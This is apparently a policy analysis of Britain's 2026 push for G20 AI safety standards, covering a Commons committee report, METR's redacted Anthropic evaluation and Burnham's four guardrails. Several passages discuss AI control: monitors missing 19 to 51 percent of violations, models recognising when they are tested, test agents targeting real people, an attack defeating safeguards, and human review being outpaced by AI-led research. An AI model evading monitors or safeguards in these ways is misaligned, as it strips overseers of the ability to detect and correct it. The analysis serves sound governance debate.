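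On the day Burnham spoke, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of 11 MPs chaired by Byrne, invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions the committee might ask, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, and whether they would accept mandatory reporting when a model deceives people, gets around safeguards or copies itself without permission.

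All four sent representatives to the committee on 13 October, according to its witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). They followed a panel of researchers that included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both left OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak founded AISI, appeared for Anthropic. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and two senior civil servants came last.

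The committee deliberately heard from the former employees first, then put their warnings directly to the companies, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said afterwards that companies could not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control", and the committee opened a long-term inquiry.

### What the committee recommended

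The committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It praised AISI but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The MPs identified ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. Sorted by what they would let the government do, the gaps look like this:

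- **Find out what companies know:** mandatory incident reporting, safety evidence before release, and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Check it:** a legal power to get access to models, and independent verification of companies' safety claims.
- **Act on it:** definitions of unacceptable harm, controls on training and internal use, stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, a power to restrict or halt deployment, and ways for injured people to get redress.

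The committee did not think one law could do all this. It suggested combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how the old and new laws would work together.

Some of these recommendations are much easier to carry out than others. Parliament could protect whistleblowers without settling any scientific question. Defining acceptable risk is harder because, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Requiring proof of safety before release could be harder still. Given AISI's doubts about current safety techniques, a strict version of that rule might amount to a ban on much more capable systems.

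### The redacted evidence

Byrne had a recent example of the problem when he questioned Burnham at the Liaison Committee on 30 November. METR had just published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with much of the most informative evidence redacted. According to Byrne's published transcript, he asked whether companies that made such redactions would really go along with Burnham's principles. Burnham did not address the redactions, but replied that people in the companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed.

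Anthropic had explained its general approach six weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some of its safety information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, or could help malicious actors. Anthropic gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, instead of publishing that information itself. It announced at the same time that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access".

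This resembles a financial audit, in which an auditor examines a company's private books and publishes an opinion on them. It is a reasonable way to protect real secrets. But a company's auditor needs a licence and can be liable for bad work, and in Britain a regulator can inspect the auditor's files. Nobody has comparable powers over METR, so readers mostly have to trust its report.

*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) is the letter that refused MPs the full report on competitive grounds. In it, White called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. She also pointed out that Dario Amodei had just proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is therefore asking for a law while withholding some of the best evidence about the problem from the people who would have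 to write that law.

Byrne (2026) argued in his reply the same day that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He is mostly right, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and MPs may not be able to judge the technical evidence. Anthropic could reduce both problems by showing the full report to AISI, which already handles unreleased models and could tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

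A select committee can formally order people in Britain to produce documents, but MPs have little power to enforce such an order, and the House of Commons last fined anyone in 1666.

### What the measures of 30 November require

Burnham also announced or promoted several domestic measures on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office presented them alongside his G20 proposals, which makes it easy to overestimate how much the domestic measures require of AI developers.

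| Measure | Purpose | What AI developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet Committee | Gets ministers to work together on AI's benefits and risks, with Burnham in the chair | Nothing |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Tightens security rules for essential services, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours | Nothing simply for developing AI, though a developer that runs a data centre could come under the rules |
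| Extra £500 million | Pays for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | Nothing, though AISI may be able to test more |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Improves cyber defences for businesses and the public | Nothing announced so far |

The 24-hour rule applies to different organisations from the incident reporting that MPs want. If an AI agent hacked a British water company, the company would have 24 hours to report the attack, but the agent's developer would have no deadline, even if it had found out first. If an agent escaped from a test without seriously harming a covered organisation, the rule would not require a report.

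The bill does not yet cover government services, so it would not have required the Department for Work and Pensions to report November's attack. The government has promised only an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should cover them. Business Quarter reported that ministers could use the bill to add requirements later, but Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

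The £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, and the announcement does not specify how much of it is for testing. More money would let AISI run more tests and pay specialists better, but it would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

### International agreement before British law

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation, Business Quarter reported. He is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may have to start introducing safeguards sooner. There is no timetable for an AI bill.

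The best argument for waiting is that Britain has little leverage alone. A developer that disliked a British testing law could launch its models later in Britain, or not at all. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld a new model from the European Union and blamed uncertainty about regulation. A rule shared across the G20 would be much harder to avoid, because no company could afford to skip all of those markets.

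Britain also has reason not to diverge from the United States. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, told reporters that Britain's special access to American models is partly why the government wants to stay closely aligned with Washington. In September, AISI lost its access when the White House objected and regained it when the White House relented, which supports his explanation.

A British law might not have helped in that case. The most obvious kind would let AISI test any model before its developer offers it in Britain. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it would not have had to give AISI access. A broader law could have required access anyway, but if Anthropic had been forced to choose between obeying that law and obeying the American government, it would probably have obeyed the American government.

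Ministers may also fear that a legal duty would undermine voluntary cooperation. A company that might otherwise choose to switch off safeguards, answer questions and lend its engineers may do only what the law requires. This concern is reasonable, but Parliament could set a minimum and leave further cooperation voluntary. The EU's AI Act already allows the AI Office to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their products in Europe. The comparison is imperfect because the EU has more than six times Britain's population, and companies would find its market harder to leave.

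However, waiting could delay binding rules for years. The government introduced the Online Safety Bill in March 2022, Parliament passed it in October 2023, and its main duties took effect in 2025. An AI bill that followed the G20 summit and moved at the same speed would start to bind companies in about 2031, after the next general election. A short bill could move faster, but even a year's delay matters if models are improving at twice their old pace.

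A company also faces no penalty for refusing in the meantime. In September, officials could at least hint that a law might be coming. On 30 November, Burnham said that international agreement comes first, which told developers that they probably have a year or more before they need to worry about a law. This weakens the leverage he is waiting to build.

Britain's position at the G20 is also weaker because it will be asking other governments to make developers report incidents quickly when it does not require this itself. The EU and California can draw on rules they have already tried, including the parts that went wrong. Having no rules leaves British negotiators free to accept whatever the others agree on, but that is a modest advantage for a country that hopes to draft the agreement.

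Waiting therefore makes much more sense for access than for transparency. A power to examine American models would work only with Washington's cooperation, so it makes sense to negotiate that first. A duty on developers to report serious incidents would depend less on that cooperation. California already imposes one on the same companies, so a British version modelled on it would hardly diverge from the United States. Parliament could pass that duty alone in 2027, and Burnham would then have a working rule to show the other G20 members before they met.

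## What a G20 presidency can and cannot deliver

Whatever Parliament does, Burnham needs other governments to sign something in November 2027. His fourth premise was that the G20 is a suitable place to do this, and the best argument for that premise is the group's membership. Every leading frontier AI developer has its headquarters in a G20 country. Together the members account for 85 percent of the world's output and two-thirds of its people, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

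Some places that matter for AI are not members of the G20. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, the United Arab Emirates is paying for huge data centres, and Norway helped launch the separate call for control of frontier models. The Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, takes part only through the EU. These gaps would matter much more for an agreement on chips than for a standard aimed at developers.

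### How the G20 reaches agreement

The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. The country holding the presidency handles the administration, sets the priorities, chairs the meetings and drafts most of the texts. Each leader appoints a personal negotiator, called a sherpa. The sherpas oversee working groups of officials on subjects such as energy or the digital economy, while finance ministers and central bankers run a parallel track. Ministers meet during the year and usually issue statements. The sherpas then negotiate a declaration, which the leaders adopt at their summit.

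The presidency gives Burnham substantial control over what G20 members discuss. He can set up a working group on testing AI models, ask AISI to brief it, and write the draft declaration that other members negotiate over. But the G20 works by consensus, so he cannot make members agree, and one determined member can keep a sentence out. If a government signs the declaration and then ignores it, no court can hear a complaint and nobody can impose a fine.

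A host that cannot get consensus has some weaker options. In Hamburg in 2017, the leaders recorded that the United States disagreed with the rest about the Paris climate agreement. In 2023, India published summaries in its own name after several ministerial meetings where members could not agree on how to describe the war in Ukraine. Members can also go ahead without a country that stays away. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the leaders who came adopted a declaration that covered responsible AI governance, according to *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, an article from the South African think tank SAIIA. Going ahead without a member can work for climate policy, because the others can still cut their own emissions. But a standard for frontier AI that the United States had rejected would miss most of the companies it was meant for.

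South Africa's G20 presidency surveyed the group's 21 members in mid-2025 for its *G20@20 Review* (2025), and 20 replied. Three quarters said the G20 had become less effective, and they blamed geopolitical tensions, an overly broad agenda and poor continuity from one year to the next.

Poor continuity is a particular problem for Burnham, whose presidency will be nearly over when the leaders sign. South Korea will hold the presidency in 2028, as the Ditchley Foundation's *From basics to breakthroughs* (2026) notes. The previous, current and incoming presidencies coordinate as a "troika", so Britain will work with the United States and South Korea throughout 2027. This is lucky because South Korea co-hosted the 2024 AI summit and may be willing to carry on the work.

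### From Miami to Manchester

The American presidency began on 1 December 2025, according to the US State Department's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025). The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Britain will presumably take over after that, since the summit falls after the usual changeover date. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, which leaves Burnham a little over eleven months between the two summits.

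Host governments shape their G20 presidencies at least a year ahead, as Rogers (2026) points out in *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, so Burnham inherited Keir Starmer's plans. In November 2025, the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* gave the themes as growth, fair trade and investment. The day after Burnham's UN speech, the Cabinet Office announced the dates of the Manchester summit and still did not mention AI. By early November, Burnham had told *The Economist* that global AI standards would be the summit's theme, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026).

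### What Washington has done with its year

*America Welcomes a New G20* (Rubio, 2025) announced four working groups and three themes. The G20 had more than 20 working groups in 2025 and most members wanted fewer, so the reduction was probably popular. The United States also dropped climate change, debt, development and inequality from the agenda, according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*. AI stayed, but mainly as a technology to promote.

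Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said the United States would ask the G20 not to build any new institutions to govern AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. The ministers agreed on a joint statement and a separate set of guidelines, the Carolina Principles.

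In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers agreed to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to aim new regulation at gaps in those rules. A member could set up an AI regulator without going against these principles. Press reports made them sound stricter than they are. The Star reported that they call on countries to avoid creating new regulators for AI, and TechRepublic reported that they favour rules about demonstrated harms, but neither instruction is in the published text.

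Burnham's main difficulty is that the ministers use the introduction to call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators, as Gökkoyun (2026) reported in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*. Burnham's call for "a single set of global principles and standards" is nearly the opposite of that position.

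Burnham still has something to build on. The G20 ministers encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to what AISI does, and the principles support international standards from specialist bodies. Kratsios also said that officials had finished the principles in a few months, so the G20 can work quickly when members have to commit to little.

The principles go to the leaders in Miami for formal adoption. Russia's G20 envoy, Marat Berdyev, said the draft declaration was at an advanced stage but that members still disagreed about some sections, particularly trade, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). If the leaders adopt the principles, Burnham will have to add to a new agreement without contradicting it. If the summit breaks down, he will have more freedom over the text but a more divided group to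 negotiate with.

The American presidency also showed how much power a host has over who attends. On 26 November 2025 Trump announced on social media that South Africa would not be invited in 2026, according to the G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2025 Johannesburg Summit*. The South Asian Herald's *US Hosts First G20 Sherpa Meeting in Washington* lists representatives of all the other members at the meeting three weeks later, with Poland as the only full guest. Channel Africa's *G20 Sherpa meeting was a success* reported South Africa's reply that a founding member did not need an invitation. That seems right in principle, but the G20 has no charter, so it has no procedure for expelling a member or for overruling a host who excludes one anyway.

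Burnham could invite South Africa back. He plans to use the host's control over invitations more narrowly, by not inviting Vladimir Putin to Manchester, although lower-ranking Russian officials could attend, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Британія виключила участь птн в саміті G20 у Манчестері* (2026). There are good reasons to keep Putin away, but Russia will still have a say in any text that needs consensus and will have less reason to help Burnham.

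### The G20's record on AI

G20 leaders endorsed the G20 AI Principles, which officials had drawn from the OECD's, at Osaka in June 2019. The five non-binding principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The G20's main contribution was probably to extend support beyond the OECD's members. China and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD, both accepted the principles, as did the United States under Trump.

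Later summits added little that anyone could check. In Riyadh in 2020, the leaders acknowledged a collection of national policies that fitted the principles. In Rome in 2021, they focused on helping small businesses adopt AI. In New Delhi in 2023, they promised to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI".

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) found that all 20 members it assessed had fully kept the New Delhi promise, but a government could pass by taking part in talks. The evidence for Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and a UN resolution that the whole General Assembly had adopted by consensus. There seems to be no comparable evidence that any developer tested or released a model differently because of a G20 text.

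Such voluntary texts can still matter, because their wording can later turn up in binding law. The EU, for example, aligned the AI Act's definition of an AI system with the OECD's.

Tax is a more encouraging precedent, up to a point. In 2013 the OECD and the G20 began a joint project against tax avoidance by multinational companies, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent. G20 members often cite this work as proof that the group can get results. But in January 2026, after the Trump administration objected, the participating governments exempted American multinationals from the main parts of the minimum tax. Burnham also wants common rules for large companies that are mostly American, so he should expect the same pressure.

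### Burnham's comparison with the financial crisis

"When the global financial crisis hit, the UK brought together the world's leading economies," Burnham said in the Prime Minister's Office release on the morning of his UN speech. Gordon Brown did host the London summit on 2 April 2009, but George W. Bush had already convened the first G20 leaders' summit in Washington the previous November.

In London the leaders announced a $1.1 trillion programme to support the world economy:

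- $500 billion more for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend, which tripled its resources to $750 billion.
- $250 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency.
- $250 billion to support trade finance, the credit that lets companies ship goods before the buyer pays.
- $100 billion in extra lending by development banks.

Some of this predated the summit, since Japan and the EU had each promised the IMF about $100 billion beforehand. The leaders also turned an existing forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), gave every G20 country a seat and told the board to look for weaknesses in the financial system.

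The sequence Burnham described to the General Assembly, common principles first and then national law, matches how the G20 introduced the Basel III bank rules. In 2010 its leaders endorsed the standards, which made banks hold more capital against losses, and each country then wrote them into its own law. But Britain scheduled the last part for January 2027, more than sixteen years after the endorsement.

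The London agreement was possible partly because the financial crisis had already hit. Lehman Brothers had collapsed less than seven months earlier, trade was shrinking and people were losing their jobs. Snower (2026), in *Towards Reconstitution of the G20*, describes the leaders' G20 as an adaptive response to that crisis. AI has produced alarming incidents but nothing on this scale. Burnham is asking leaders to act before a crisis happens, which is wiser but much harder to persuade them to do.

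Governments also controlled most of what they promised in 2009. They could lend their money to the IMF, and they already licensed the banks. Several had just rescued some of those banks, which put them in a strong position to set terms. Most G20 governments have no comparable power over the companies that own the frontier models.

Cooperation on AI has similar economics to cooperation on stimulus spending in 2009. A country that spent heavily to revive its economy then also helped its neighbours, because some of the money went on imports, so each government wanted the others to spend too. A country that slows its AI companies makes everyone a little safer but bears most of the cost itself. In both cases, governments do better if they act together. The difference is that in 2009 governments could check on one another by reading published budgets, as they could by other means with the nuclear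 test ban.

The London summit also had institutions ready to carry out its decisions. The IMF had staff, rules and a way of moving money, and the Basel Committee had been working on bank supervision since the 1970s. AI has the OECD, the standards bodies and a network of national institutes that is barely two years old. Even the older institutions have lost favour with the current host, the United States. RIA Novosti carried press reports that it had not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to Miami.

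American support is the most important condition. Barack Obama wanted the London deal, while the Trump administration has spent its G20 year asking for lighter regulation and no new AI bodies. Unless US policy changes, the comparison mainly shows that Burnham lacks the American support the London deal had.

Stan also reports that the chair of the FSB told G20 finance ministers around the start of September that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Burnham could therefore raise AI through the finance track, where members think the G20 works best, without asking for a new institution. But finance ministers, who can make banks prepare for attacks, have little control over how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains a model.

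### The UN and the AI summits

The G20 is competing with other forums. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting open to all UN members, and companies and civil society also take part. It is due to meet in New York in 2027, after Geneva in 2026.

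| Forum | Who takes part | Speed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | One leaders' summit a year, with ministers meeting in between | A declaration by consensus, not legally binding |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | One main report a year | Advice only |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, plus companies and civil society | One meeting a year | Discussion, with a summary by the co-chairs |
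| AI summit series | Whoever the host invites | Four summits between November 2023 and February 2026 | Voluntary declarations and, in Seoul, promises by companies |

The UN has the best claim to represent all countries. Most countries will use frontier AI without a seat at the G20, and a government that had no part in writing a standard has less reason to adopt it. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. China told the Chapel Hill meeting that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The G20's advantage is that both countries currently take part and have just agreed on a text there, though a thin one.

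The AI summits are more flexible than the G20. A host can leave out a government that would block an agreement, and can ask companies to sign promises, which G20 declarations do not include. But each host can change the agenda, as France did after Bletchley and Seoul. The G20 has the same weakness, and 2026 and 2027 may be a good example of it.

Burnham can use more than one forum. The UN panel could supply scientific evidence that no single government controls, the AI summits could bring in the companies, and the G20 leaders could endorse a short list of shared duties. But none of these forums could easily keep a technical standard up to date.

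The London summit dealt with a similar problem by giving the FSB a continuing job. In Manchester, leaders could ask the OECD to maintain a common incident report and the network of AI institutes to keep the testing methods up to date. Both would report to each later presidency. Washington might object to this too, but not on the grounds that Burnham was building a new institution.

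## The Manchester Compact and its four guardrails

In September Burnham had a venue and wanted common standards, but he had no list of what they should contain. He offered a first version on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee. Liam Byrne asked him about "AI systems that are advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe". In reply, Burnham read two passages from AISI's letter and then set out four principles.

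He told the MPs that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and no unique approach that everyone must adopt, according to the transcript that Byrne published. He wanted the principles put forward before the Miami summit, where the United States hands over the presidency, so that Britain could start convening other governments afterwards. A release from the Prime Minister's Office that afternoon called the principles guardrails and the hoped-for agreement a Manchester Compact. The four principles contain no numbers, deadlines or tests.

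Burnham said the idea came out of recent conversations with AISI, other leaders and the AI companies. On 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and pressed both on what they were seeing in their research and how much the pace worried them. The plan went out before he spoke to Sam Altman of OpenAI, which he intended to do in the following days. King Charles had also been bringing people together on the subject, and a session was due at the palace.

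### What changed between September and November

| | 22 September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Central aim | Safe development, with "transparency and access" | "humans must always retain control over AI systems" |
| Form | One set of global principles and standards | A compact built on four guardrails, with standards from AISI to discuss |
| Who looks inside the companies | Governments, through access | Independent experts |
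| Main worry | AI as a multiplier of risk | AI that builds more capable AI without people |

The September aims were mostly about what companies disclose and how carefully they work, both of which a company can decide to improve. Keeping humans "always" in control depends on how AI systems behave, which no company can yet guarantee.

The word "access" also disappeared. "Independent experts" could mean AISI or, equally, a private group such as METR, whose report a government would have to take on trust. Britain had nearly lost its early access to American models that autumn, so Burnham may have chosen a demand that Washington would find easier to accept, though this is a guess. AISI may still do much of the checking.

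Burnham deliberately chose the word "guardrails", crediting it to Trump and saying that using it meant "we are all talking the same language". But so far the two men share little beyond the word. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### AISI's draft standards and its offer of help

Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the Miami summit on 14 December. AISI did not appear to have done so by 5 December.

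The closest thing to a draft of the standards is AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. It said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge while a model is still in development. AISI planned to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was not seeking to mandate anything. Seven weeks later, the planned standards were international and due soon. AISI will presumably publish an outline before Miami, and it will probably cover monitoring, since AISI released a primer and a research paper on that subject on 2 December.

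Burnham also opened up AISI's expertise to other countries. Much of this cooperation already exists. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. In 2026 AISI also signed an agreement with Australia's institute, issued a joint statement with Germany and worked with its American counterpart to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI can share software and training with anyone, but sharing what it learns from unreleased models will be harder, because companies show it those models voluntarily and might stop if the results went to every G20 government.

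The companies were also offered AISI's support with independent evaluation. If AISI helps a company design its safeguards and later judges whether they work, it is partly evaluating its own work. For the same reason, many countries stop accountants from auditing books they helped to prepare.

### Human control

Burnham's first aim has three parts: that "AI does what we want", that people "can tell when it is going wrong", and that they can "step in".

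Burnham's own experts, the directors of AISI, had just told him in a letter that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want, as *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported. If this guardrail is taken literally, no frontier model on sale meets it, and a G20 text that enforced it would ban them all. Burnham can't want that, because he also wants AI to transform healthcare.

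Good behaviour is more sensibly read as a goal for researchers, with noticing and stopping bad behaviour as the requirement. Similarly, a driving instructor cannot ensure that a learner drives well, but can use a second brake pedal to stop the car.

That means relying heavily on monitoring to make up for the missing guarantee. Developers typically have one AI agent watch another, reading both its actions and the text in which it reasons about what to do. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing. Monitorability is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on through AISI's tests of unreleased models. It found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

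A requirement that an inspector could check might oblige a developer to monitor every agent it runs internally, plant violations to measure how many its monitors miss, and stop all its agents within a set time in an unannounced drill. A developer that fails must cut back what its agents may do.

Methods for most of this already exist. OpenAI says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. AISI has attacked companies' internal monitors to find their weak points. In July, agents in AISI's own tests targeted real people. It then paused its riskiest hacking evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

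Choosing the pass mark is harder. As a monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of known violations, and 51 percent when it could read the other model's reasoning. If an agent breaks the rules five times and each miss is independent of the others, the monitor will miss all five about once in 4,000 tries at the 19 percent rate and about once in 29 at the 51 percent rate. In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent, because an excuse that gets past a monitor once will probably get past it again. Some violations are also serious enough that a single miss could do great harm.

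Burnham also did not say who "we" are. A stop button is enough if the company's own staff are to step in, but the government would need a legal power to halt a model. Britain does not have that power, which Byrne's committee recommended in November.

### Transparency and rapid incident reporting

Burnham wants governments and the public to hear about the risks, with developers "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". This is the easiest guardrail to turn into a standard, because the EU and California have already set reporting deadlines that G20 members could borrow. The members would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon developers must report it, and which government receives the report when a developer in one country causes an incident in another.

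The biggest gap in the existing rules concerns models that a company uses but has not released. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. California normally asks large developers for a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, so a model could enter internal use just after one summary and be public before the next. A G20 standard could instead require a developer to tell a national testing body within, say, a week of starting to use a much more capable model internally.

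The phrase "what they know" also favours companies that monitor their agents badly, since they know less and have less to report. Companies therefore need to be required to monitor their agents as well as report on them.

Governments and the public also need different information about AI incidents, because publishing a full account of how an agent broke into a network would help the next attacker. Security researchers announce a flaw but withhold the details until someone has fixed it, and AI incidents could be disclosed in much the same way.

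None of this is binding unless governments make it law. A coalition of American campaign groups made this point to US senators in a September letter, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary promises of transparency, but wrote that these cover only what the companies allow.

### Independent verification

In the Downing Street release, "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". Burnham described these experts to the MPs as "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but the release leaves that out.

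Third-party evaluators have mostly tested models from outside the company, shortly before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the day before Burnham's UN speech, argues that this arrangement lets evaluators examine risks that depend on how a company uses its own models, and gives them access under stronger security controls.

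GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that evaluators cover at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue the aims they should. Evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter and have a clear way to report serious concerns. A G20 text could adopt that list almost unchanged, and anyone could check whether the reports had been published.

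Embedding evaluators inside the company would also help with models that recognise when they are being tested, because the evaluators can read records of a model's ordinary work as well as test it.

The practice is new. GovAI notes that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to being one, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) mentions a first pilot with OpenAI.

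Staffing should not be the obstacle. METR used the equivalent of two and a half people to study one question at one company. At that rate, covering GovAI's three areas at five companies would take about 38 people. Even if it took three times as many, companies that spend billions on computing could pay for them many times over.

Independence is scarcer, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. A government body may not be independent either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American testing centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord between Trump and the AI companies lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. If the compact let each country decide who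 counts as independent, the United States could say that its companies already comply.

A useful standard would therefore have to stop developers from choosing and dismissing their evaluators at will. It should also let evaluators say publicly what kind of evidence a company has redacted and whether seeing it would change readers' conclusions.

### AI for good, and out of the hands of bad actors

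Burnham's last guardrail is that "the public can be confident AI is a force for good, not harm", with AI "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors".

Much of this cannot become a standard. Public confidence is a matter of opinion, and a good advertising campaign could raise it without making anything safer. Companies also build frontier models for general use, so a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison.

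Keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them is more concrete. Before releasing a model whose hacking or biological skills pass an agreed level, a developer could be required to let outside experts attack its safeguards for a fixed number of hours and to publish how well they held. Companies already use filters that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic at first gave its models with the strongest hacking skills only to selected organisations.

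These methods can fail. In February AISI published an automated attack that defeats the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. It also studied open biological models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but others could undo it by training the models further.

Open models are the main difficulty, because nobody can recall them once they are released. AISI found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Rules that covered only closed models would therefore delay the spread of these capabilities by about half a year. Defenders could use that time to fix flaws, but the delay would fall well short of keeping AI from people who would misuse it.

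G20 members may also disagree about who the bad actors are. Burnham told the MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". He had accused Russian agencies of forging the BBC's branding, and Russia belongs to the G20. Poorer countries may suspect that the countries treated as good actors will be the rich ones. G20 members would probably find it easier to agree on a list of forbidden acts, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers, than on a list of bad actors.

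### A company that lets AI run most of its research

A company's AI agents could choose the experiments, write the code, train trial versions of the next model and summarise the findings, while people read the summaries and approve the results. This would not be recursive self-improvement as AISI defines it, because people still take part. The leading companies seem to be moving towards this arrangement.

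The company would claim to pass the human control guardrail because nothing goes ahead without a signature. But a signature is a meaningful check only if the reviewer has time to examine the result and understands it. If ten researchers each spend 40 hours a week approving results and the agents produce 400 results a week, each result gets an hour of review. If the agents become four times as productive, each gets fifteen minutes, even though the written rule hasn't changed. The reviewers also depend on summaries written by the systems they are supposed to control. The company fails this guardrail unless it has good monitors and its reviewers regularly reject results.

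A company that hands its research to AI could meet the transparency guardrail while disclosing little. Handing over research is not an incident, so a duty to report incidents would apply only if something went visibly wrong. The company could publish a figure for how much of its research AI leads, as Anthropic did, but Burnham's wording does not clearly require this.

Independent verification would put the most useful pressure on such a company. A test of the finished model would reveal little about how the company made it, but evaluators could tell whether human approval was real if they could read the agents' raw records and see how often people overruled the agents. The company passes if it hosts the evaluators and lets them publish, but passes only in part if it redacts the key evidence.

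The aim of AI for good is hardly relevant to the case, since the company could satisfy it completely by looking for cancer drugs. The main exception is security, because *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists theft and internal misuse among the ways a model can do harm before release.

So a company could meet three of the guardrails, at least on paper, make a reasonable case that it meets the fourth, and keep moving towards AI that builds itself, which Burnham called a dangerous tipping point.

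### Reactions, and the missing limit on self-improvement

Byrne told Burnham the principles were "really good to hear" and that they echoed his committee's report. Both include incident reporting and independent verification, but the committee also wanted definitions of unacceptable harm, protection for whistleblowers and a power to halt deployment. It is now collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, which would go well beyond a compact.

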